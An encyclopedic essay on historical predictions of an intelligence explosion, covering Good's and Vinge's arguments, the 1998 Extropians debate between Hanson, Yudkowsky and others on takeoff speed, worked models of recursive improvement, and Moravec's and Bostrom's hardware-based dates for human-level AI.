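# Predictions of an intelligence explosion and the debate over whether visible progress would come first

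## What was being predicted, and three questions about timing

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines able to design better machines raise machine intelligence far above the human level. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century. Around 2000, a small group of researchers, programmers and science-fiction writers, many of them in touch through email lists, argued about when one would happen, how fast it would go, and whether the rest of the world would notice anything beforehand. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI, which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Much of the disagreement was about how long takeoff would last.

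### The argument for an explosion

In 1951, Alan Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for this.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

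The definition starts from a machine already far above the human level, so a machine that merely equalled a human being would not qualify. In a British television broadcast of August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said it was pointless to build a machine only as clever as a person, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good answered that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, an ultraintelligent one could fairly probably be built "at double the cost". An earlier version of the argument, in Good (1962), starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then moves to one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and then to one with that of the baby Newton, for a small percentage more. The makers would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

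"Double the cost" is a guess about how intelligence grows with spending, and Good did not derive it from anything. Each machine in his argument designs a better one, but the argument doesn't establish how much better or how long the design takes. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, machines could keep improving but at an ever slower rate. Good's premises support only the-conclusion that machines would take over the work of improving machines, not that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as he thought.

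Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also expected people to see impressive things first. Simulating all the neurons of a whole man might cost a hundred billion dollars, and Good doubted that funders would put up more than about a hundred million pounds before they had seen the machine. In the meantime, he expected people and computers working in very close partnership to do the best intellectual work, and their achievements by about 1980 to encourage larger grants. In this account, visible progress helps bring about the ultraintelligent machine as well as being a sign that it is coming.

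### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea a new name and a narrower range of dates. His essay began as a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four routes to intelligence greater than human:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
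- large computer networks which, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using the computer counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

Every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He admitted that enthusiasts had been promising AI in thirty years for the past thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast does not depend on the success of AI research. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

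Vinge argued for speed by analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can simulate what-ifs in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would outpace people by a comparable margin, and could use that advantage to make still more intelligent minds in still less time. The transition would therefore probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

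An analogy of this kind makes a large speed-up plausible but gives no basis for choosing between days and decades. Vinge seems to have held the speed claim less tightly than the rest. In a 1998 reply to critics, who most often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, he reduced his position to two points, neither of which mentions speed. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the second was that progress after it would be harder to understand than any before. When one critic, Max More, questioned the speed, Vinge replied that he still expected a "superfast" transition, but that a slow one, a "soft takeoff", would be much safer and that he hoped for it.

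Vinge's 1993 essay supports two answers to the question of whether there would be warning. He listed symptoms to look for as the event approached, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, true technological unemployment, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He also described signs that it would not happen, such as hardware performance leveling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. Yet he thought the triggering event itself would likely be unexpected, perhaps even by the researchers responsible, whom he imagined protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. These claims are compatible, since the symptoms might show roughly when the event would come without showing the exact day. But some readers concluded from the essay that the world would have years of notice, and others that it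 would have none.

### Several things called the singularity

Vinge called the event "the singularity", a word that soon had too many meanings. Decades earlier, John von Neumann had used it for the point towards which ever-accelerating technology seemed to be heading, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity. He chose the word for its use in physics and mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a model that works well everywhere else breaks down.

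Other people heard "infinity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who wrote more about the subject than almost anyone else in the group, complained of this in a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published in March 2000 and that Yudkowsky (2001) reposted to a mailing list the following year. The letter includes the bit of arithmetic behind the confusion, which he and others had entertained "half-seriously". Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Now let AIs running on those computers do the research instead. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total is

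2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. The sum is correct. It assumes that research waits on nothing except thinking speed, and that each doubling takes no more thought than the last. Vinge, for his part, denied that his singularity involved anything becoming infinite.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted uses of the term "singularity" into three schools in a blog post for what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

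| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up | Progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions, AI included | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vernor Vinge |
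| Intelligence explosion | Technology that improves intelligence closes a loop, since intelligence produces technology | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

He pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, some forecasters extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, through the arrival of superhuman AI and on to 2099. The event-horizon school thinks that what follows superhuman AI can't be predicted, and the intelligence-explosion school thinks progress would be far faster than this forecast implies.

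The word "singularity" has other senses too. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) has separate entries for technology that speeds up its own development and for the emergence of superintelligence alone. An old FAQ of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, used the word for an inflection point, the moment when progress is at its fastest and about to slow down. For questions of timing, the most useful definition is in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), which defines the singularity as the transition in history marked by the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. This definition keeps Vinge's essential idea without assuming a particular speed or growth curve, or that anything becomes infinite.

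### Arrival, takeoff and warning

With the word pinned down, a forecast of the singularity still bundles together answers to three separate questions.

One question is when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters now call an answer an AI timeline. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* uses the term for expectations about the date of human-level AI or a similar milestone.

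One question is how long takeoff lasts. The 2001 glossary defines a hard takeoff as one in which a mind reaches superintelligence, or close to it, in "days or hours". Later usage is looser. Alignment Forum's *AI takeoff* counts a takeoff of minutes, days or months as hard, on the reasoning that society would have no time to respond. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives two reasons to expect one: the learning algorithm might need more than the available hardware can provide, or the AI might need feedback from real-world events, which don't speed up when the AI thinks faster.

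How much noticeable progress would come before takeoff? Machines might take over one profession after another for decades before any of them could do everything. Or the field might look stuck until the week takeoff begins.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two. The four cases below are invented and are viewed from the year 2000.

| Case | Human-level AI arrives | Takeoff lasts | First signs that nobody could miss | From those signs to superintelligence |
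|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, hard | 2008 | three weeks | 2008, during takeoff | under three weeks |
| Early, soft | 2010 | 15 years | 2003 | 22 years |
| Late, hard | 2065 | four days | 2030 | 35 years |
| Late, soft | 2070 | 30 years | 2070 | 30 years |

The late, hard case has both the shortest takeoff and the longest warning in the table. For thirty-five years, machines get visibly better at nearly everything except AI research, and then one of them masters that too. In the late, soft case, the field stagnates for seventy years until one expensive machine works, and that machine then improves slowly. Someone who saw nothing remarkable in 2005 could rule out the early, soft case, but could not tell whether superintelligence was three, sixty, or ninety-five years away.

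People had understandable reasons for treating the questions as one. If ultraintelligence costs only twice as much as human-level intelligence, as Good guessed, the two milestones fall so close together that one date will do for both. The 2001 definition of a hard takeoff goes further and lets the process begin below the human level, in which case the machine passes that level during the takeoff, perhaps in an afternoon. An abrupt ending also sounds like a surprise, though the late, hard case shows that it need not be one.

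An intelligence explosion could be gradual, with machines improving machines at a slowly rising pace over many years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano holds roughly this view. He thinks an explosion is "very likely" and predicts a slow takeoff, according to an EA Forum discussion of the differences between a singularity, an intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff.

### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

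Much of the argument took place on the Extropians list, an email forum whose members favoured futuristic science, anarcho-capitalist ethics and long disputes about policy in the remote future. One archive, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, has about 256,000 messages. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used the list for a two-week open debate on Vinge's idea. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he had first invited written comments from 34 people and received them from 13. Yudkowsky (1999) announced a smaller list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible, and relayed three long-standing complaints about the Extropians: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts.

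The first message to another list, SL4, was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four", and the list's subjects included superintelligent AI and risks to human survival. On 27 July of that year Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant that the AI would remain benevolent towards people as it rewrote its own design. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013.

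## The 1998 exchange on how fast change would follow

Most of the arguments about takeoff speed made around 2000 had already come up in a debate Hanson ran on the Extropians list in September 1998. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) had asked for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings. Hanson's invitees included Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but none of the three sent a comment. Vinge replied to the people who did, and anyone on the list could join in from 6 to 19 September.

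Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his claims. Failing that, he wanted the others to agree that Vinge had not backed them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was busy, and that a coherent analysis from somebody else should count too. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) told the list that Vinge had warned that his university work might make him "slow and/or brief". Much of the argument about speed was between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

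### Vinge's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used his comment to split Vinge's position into three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- verticality: at some point, technology starts to develop extremely fast;
- superintelligence: people create minds greater than human;
- unpredictability: nobody can foresee what lies beyond that point.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) credits Bostrom with first noting the three main meanings of the word "singularity". Bostrom doubted the claim of unpredictability and thought that, if true, it would make preparing pointless. He took verticality more seriously, but thought it depended on superintelligence. Without superintelligence, nanotechnology, the ability to build almost anything molecule by molecule, would not be enough, because human engineers would still have a huge job designing complicated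 machines. He guessed that, given powerful enough hardware, superintelligent software might follow in as little as a few years.

Vinge agreed about nanotechnology. He described verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and supported it with an analogy from his 1993 essay, which compared natural selection, human thought and faster machines.

In *Singularity*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) argued that most thoughtful people would accept the prospect of superhuman AI and a barely imaginable world given a billion years. Vinge expected the AI within decades and the strange world within a few years after that, so the disagreement was entirely about timing. Hanson took the analogy to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years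 while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in growth. Even if the link were real, one would still need to know how much extra progress a given increase in speed produces.

Vinge never gave a number for that. On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He then ranked some scenarios by likelihood, remarking that it was "really foolish" to bet:

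1. a very hard takeoff, in which superhuman intelligence arises from great numbers of small processes spread across a network;
2. no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage very complex software;
3. in a tie, intelligence amplification, meaning people made smarter by their machines, and "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its technology merging into one global organism.

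Vinge expected the Metaman takeoff to be very gentle. He thought amplification might develop slowly but be explosive once it came, and that it could "sneak up on us" from research that did not look relevant. He gave no probabilities for the scenarios on his list, so a very hard takeoff could be first on it and still be less likely than not. Oddly, his two leading scenarios are also the most extreme.

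Vinge had explained the no-singularity scenario in his reply to More, calling it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". In this scenario, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software improves by only a fixed amount in that time, and large projects keep failing because of their complexity. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, but suggested watching how people build very large systems. If they went on engineering them deterministically, he would bet on the no-singularity scenario. If in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described in biological terms, a singularity was probably on the way.

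Hanson gave up on Vinge at this point ("O.K. Uncle"). He wrote that he had assumed Vinge had a specific analysis to defend, but that Vinge instead had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast things would happen and was unwilling to elaborate on them. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had offered his analogy twice, but nobody could derive a speed from it.

### Computers that design faster computers

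Yudkowsky gave Hanson a better argument to criticize. In a post of 18 September 1998, which Hanson kept on his website with others from the exchange (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he quoted it as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. It is an earlier version of the argument about shrinking doubling times in Yudkowsky's letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*.

In this version, computers reach human-equivalent levels around 2035 if progress continues at its old rate. They then take over the research, and the time it takes to double their speed falls from two years to one year to six months and so on, for a total of four years. Yudkowsky called this a fairly pessimistic projection because only the speed of thought improves, not the quality.

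Sandberg describes a more careful model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had worked out in 1985. It treats computer scientists as a community with a fixed number of humans and a growing number of machines. People spend money on machines at a constant rate, and the computing power they can buy per dollar doubles every four years at first. The doubling time is inversely proportional to the size of the community, so it falls to two years once the community is twice as large. The model reaches infinity in under five years if the initial budget is enough to buy machines equal to the entire human community every year. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times longer, because most of the growth comes from machines already at work.

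Both models assume that twice as much thinking halves the time to the next improvement. Hanson thought that this was where they went wrong.

### Hanson's case for diminishing returns

Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast hardware improved. If it was everybody's, hardware should have improved faster as humanity grew, but the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time for computers. If it was only hardware designers', the doubling time should have fallen as the industry hired more of them. Hanson believed it had not, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He also did not expect that doubling the number of people in computer research next year would halve the doubling time.

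The hiring example is weaker than it looks, because two engineers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so they are worth less than one engineer who thinks twice as fast. Hanson's written comment has a version that avoids this problem. He pointed out that computers had been making each engineer more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated. The engineers had become "smarter", but their design tasks had also become harder.

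His general reason was that people usually make the easiest improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for later. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each further year of schooling adds less. Factory workers keep getting faster at a job, but ever more slowly. IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century as the world learned better ways to think and teach, but the rise was steady. Some people imagined an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. It would become infinitely intelligent in a finite time if, as they assumed, the task never got harder.

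The computer industry is the best of these comparisons, because its products help make the next generation of products. The student and the factory worker are weaker comparisons because each is one brain learning one body of skills. Nobody denied that such learning levels off, but an AI that redesigns itself can change the brain that does the learning.

Hanson's other objection was that a one-time gain in productivity gives no reason to expect permanently faster growth. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year, and faster computers suddenly make some kinds of work cheaper and raise total output by 10%. The following year, the economy grows by 3% again, from a higher starting point. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, which would give each gain some lasting effect on the growth rate. But he thought this had been happening for millennia, and that it gave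 no reason to expect faster acceleration than that already seen in history.

Hanson disputed the prediction that godlike beings would emerge within weeks, but he still expected great change. According to Sandberg, in one of Hanson's own models from 1998, machines replace human workers as the machines get cheaper, and the economy then doubles in months instead of years. That would have been the largest change in history, and the model produces it without assuming that technology improves faster in the larger economy.

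### What feedback can and cannot show

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the arithmetic to illustrate positive feedback and that it was implausible as a forecast. Nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human engineers. He called it a "least-case argument". Even if AIs only thought faster, he argued, progress would no longer follow the human curve, and he expected nanotechnology, quantum computing and better minds to make the curve much steeper.

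Yudkowsky thought he could produce an AI with transhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him. He expected the singularity to follow "between one hour and one year later". He admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of the fast technology involved, and he took the word of Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, that it was possible.

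Yudkowsky mainly argues in his reply that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much has already been made. He had made a similar point a week earlier, when Hanson observed that past breakthroughs had changed growth rates, not levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had made humans smarter, and smarter humans had improved their culture, but human intelligence had never improved human intelligence. For an AI that rewrites itself, the equation takes a different form, y′ = P(y), in which the speed of improvement, y′, is a function of the present level, y. He said that he would bet all his worldly possessions against a real AI following even this equation. He used it only to show that analogies with human history were flawed.

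The equation does show that, but it does not show that growth would be explosive, because P could be almost any function. The AI improves explosively if P rises steeply with y, but keeps improving at a modest pace forever if P flattens out. Yudkowsky also said that experts on everything from sexual selection to competing technical standards would all say that positive feedback "vastly speeds things up". But growing faster than without feedback is a much weaker result than reaching superintelligence within a year.

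Part of the disagreement was about how discoveries in AI are made. Hanson thought if progress came from half a dozen big insights, somebody could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that was far from the case, he concluded that there must be many small insights that take years to learn. He cited Douglas Lenat, who had written EURISKO, a program that improved its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and had turned to collecting common-sense knowledge piece by piece in a project called Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wrong and Cyc was failing. He also noted that general relativity can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand. This is a fair answer to Hanson's one-page argument, but it doesn't settle how many such insights it would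 take to get from a human-level AI to a much better one.

Yudkowsky's most careful treatment was *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a long essay prompted by the comments. It related three quantities: an AI's intelligence, its computing power, and how efficiently it turns that power into intelligence. A more intelligent AI can rewrite its code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. The AI takes off if each round yields at least as much as the one before, and gets stuck if each yields less.

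Yudkowsky expected the AI to get stuck somewhere below the human level, because it could tune its code but could not yet understand its own architecture. Once it could, a "sharp snap upwards" would carry it quickly past human intelligence. He took seriously the chance that it would stall at the human level instead. He noted that all humans have about the same intelligence, which might mean that there is a natural barrier there. But people don't wire their own brains, so the human level might have nothing to do with how hard it is for a mind to redesign itself. He estimated that a stall at that level would last at most ten years, but did not derive the figure.

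### Total computing power

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, tried to repair Vinge's argument without relying on any such feedback. He suggested that perhaps computers had not yet sped up growth because the world still had too little computing power to matter. If Moore's law continued and the number of computers grew with the economy, computers would have more total power than human brains within a few decades. Finney supposed that they would then have thousands, millions and eventually billions of times humanity's power. If their problem-solving methods were as good as human ones, their ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

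Finney's argument answers Hanson's historical objection well. Adding one robot to a factory with a thousand workers changes little, but that is weak evidence about a factory with a million robots. The argument is much less helpful on how fast change would come. Hanson replied that if total computing power kept growing at its present rate, it would double about every two years, which might not be enough for Vinge's scenario. At that rate, going from parity with humanity to a thousand times its power takes about 20 years, a million times takes 40, and a billion times takes 60. That is a soft takeoff, unless the machines also shorten the doubling time. Finney's argument also depends on the computers having human-quality methods, which he simply assumed they would.

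Finney suspected that economic growth might be the wrong thing to measure, since laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which they could absorb change was already one of the limits on growth.

### More's surge

Max More, a philosopher who had helped found the Extropian movement, thought this limit would hold for superintelligence too. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come. As Vinge noted, this put him at odds with most people, who found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step from there to superintelligence.

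More argued first that the step itself could be slow. There were already billions of human-level minds, and the cognitive scientists among them had not worked out how to make people smarter. An AI might think much faster than one human, but a community of humans can divide a problem and work on its parts at the same time. Speed would not make a major difference without better ideas about what intelligence is. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

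His second argument applies even if superintelligence appears overnight. To change the world, it would still have to run experiments and wait for their results, and it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines that work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around the new machines. More therefore expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. Progress would accelerate more than anyone was used to, but its curve would never go vertical. The strength of the surge would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. One or a few would hardly affect the economy as a whole.

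More's argument about institutions is his best. It holds even if intelligence is easy to improve, and it explains why a very clever mind might still be slow to cure a disease or build a power station. But he concedes that physical change could be fast if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrive before superintelligence. His argument is also weaker for work done inside a computer. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites its own software, which does not have to raise capital or wait for a company to reorganise. Both could be right if an AI improved within weeks but took years to change the rest of the world.

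The number of superintelligences also might not stay small. People can copy software as soon as they have the hardware to run it, and Hanson's machine economy grows quickly partly because manufacturers can produce new workers on demand, whereas human workers take years to grow up.

### The difficulty factor

Engineers had been using each chip to help design the next one for years. Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, accepted that this loop between computers and computer design led to growth, but saw no reason why the growth should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

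Simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that the first doubling of their thinking speed takes *T* years. Each doubling after that needs *d* times as much work as the one before, where *d* is the difficulty factor. When the machines start on the *n*th doubling, they already think 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as fast as they did at first, but the work has grown by a factor of *d*ⁿ⁻¹. The *n*th doubling therefore takes

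*T* × (*d*/2)ⁿ⁻¹ years.

If *d* is less than 2, the machines' speed grows faster than the work does. Each doubling is shorter than the last, and all of them together take

*T* / (1 − *d*/2) years.

If *d* is exactly 2, speed and work grow at the same rate, so the doublings come at regular intervals. If *d* is more than 2, work grows faster than speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The following example sets *T* to two years, as in Yudkowsky's illustration.

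| *d* | First four doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | no end |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | 67 years | no end |

Every row has positive feedback, since the machines always use their higher speed to work on the next doubling. Growth still slows down when *d* is 2.5, so pointing to feedback, as Yudkowsky did, could not answer Sullivan. When *d* is 1.9, growth is mathematically an explosion, but for the first few doublings an observer could hardly tell it apart from steady exponential growth.

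Economists write the same condition as X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge and g is a constant. Sandberg notes that X grows exponentially if φ equals 1 and reaches infinity in a finite time if φ is above 1. The two versions match if φ = 2 − log₂*d*. A *d* of 2 then gives φ = 1, and Yudkowsky's *d* of 1 gives φ = 2. Sandberg argues that a model that reaches infinity can still be useful, because the infinity marks the point where something the model leaves out starts to dominate.

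In these terms, Yudkowsky's illustration has *d* = 1, meaning that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Finney's stock of computers, which doubles every two years, behaves like the row for *d* = 2. Hanson was in effect claiming that *d* is 2 or more, because he thought design tasks had become harder as fast as engineers had become more capable.

His evidence supports a weaker claim. If hardware keeps doubling at regular intervals while the research effort behind it grows, *d* equals the factor by which that effort grows during one doubling. With two-year doublings, effective effort would have to grow by about 41% a year for *d* to reach 2. At 20% a year, *d* would be 1.44, and machines that took over the research would complete all their doublings in about seven years. A steady Moore's law therefore rules out *d* = 1, but whether it rules out an explosion depends on the figures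 Hanson did not have.

Murphy's Counterpoint is more pessimistic than any row in the table. Under it, software improves with the logarithm of hardware power, so doubling the software's effectiveness requires squaring the hardware power, and no fixed value of *d* is large enough to describe that. Sandberg mentions a similar rule for science, Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of total investment.

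Yudkowsky's considered view was that the difficulty changes along the way. His bottlenecks are stretches where *d* is above 2, and his snap is a stretch where *d* falls well below 2. To get from the snap to a singularity within an hour to a year, he also needed a small *T*. With *d* = 1, the whole process takes twice as long as the first doubling, so the first doubling would have to take between half an hour and six months. The two years in his illustration came from human engineers designing chips. An AI editing its own code might well be quicker, but nobody in 1998 could measure by how much.

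More's objection concerns what goes into *T*. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years, with eighteen months spent thinking and six months spent building and testing chips. If *d* stays at 1, the thinking time halves with every doubling, but suppose the building and testing always take six months. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.88 years and so on, but never less than six months. Ten of them take eight years instead of four, and the speed never becomes infinite. This is what More means by a surge, growth that is far faster than anything in history but still exponential. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had made the same point in his comment, writing that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took. Yudkowsky answered that he expected nanotechnology to shorten the building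 and testing as well.

When Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed the argument in 2008, Yudkowsky accepted that a loop can contain a slow step. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined that engineers at the chip maker Intel suddenly had desk computers from ten years earlier or later. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen or seventeen, respectively, because the speed of those computers did not limit the engineers' work. Speed would limit it if the engineers themselves were programs running on the chips.

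## How the dates were worked out, 1997 to 2003

The arguments about takeoff speed start from a machine at roughly the human level and don't include a date for it. Forecasters around 2000 mostly worked out the date from computer hardware, because records of computer speed went back a century and nobody had anything similar for progress towards general intelligence. They estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second, extrapolated the growth in computer speed to find the year it would reach that number, and then allowed some time for software.

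### How fast is a brain?

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres lead out of it. Each one signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image, and Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten such images a second. As a roboticist he knew that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

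100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that efficiency. One three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, and would have put the brain at about a billion MIPS.

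The scaling step is also uncertain, because two reasonable measures give answers that differ by a factor of 100. Moravec scaled by size, but he also gave neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons gives 1 million MIPS, which the fastest supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded. Size may be the better measure if the connections between neurons do much of the computing.

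In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and worked out an upper one by counting signals. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true number could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

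The 10¹⁷ estimate is for a computer that simulates every neuron separately. The 10¹⁴ estimate is for one that replaces each group of about a thousand neurons with a program that does the same job with less computation, which requires knowing what each group does. Bostrom recognized that if people can learn this only by building a whole brain first, this shortcut will become possible only after human-level AI exists. The lower hardware estimate therefore assumes some progress on software.

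### From operations to a year

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speed doubles every *D* years, the fastest computer reaches a speed *B* after

*D* × log₂(*B* / 1.5 × 10¹²) years.

The lower brain estimate is about 67 times the speed of the 1997 machine, and the upper one is about 67,000 times. The doubling time, *D*, was less certain. Bostrom gave eighteen months as the usual statement of Moore's law, but it had earlier been two years, and the latest data suggested twelve months.

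| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |

The dates in the table span 26 years. Bostrom used only the two shorter doubling times, and his published dates are slightly later than the table's, at 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. He probably used the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for the upper estimate, since it gives exactly 2015 and 2024.

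The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, so large errors in that estimate change the date relatively little. A tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years, and a thousandfold error shifts it by ten to twenty years. People could therefore disagree enormously about the brain's computing power and still agree that the hardware would arrive within a few decades.

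The predicted dates depend about as much on the choice of computer as on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom's dates are for the best supercomputer in the world, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had one as powerful. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a rare $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available cheaply. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once the computers to run them cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. His estimate for the brain is the same as Bostrom's lower one, so most of the gap between Bostrom's 2004–2008 and Moravec's 2020s comes from assuming a $1,000 computer instead of a supercomputer.

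His date is easy to reproduce. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, put a high-end PC at about 1,000 MIPS. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each, which gives 2025.

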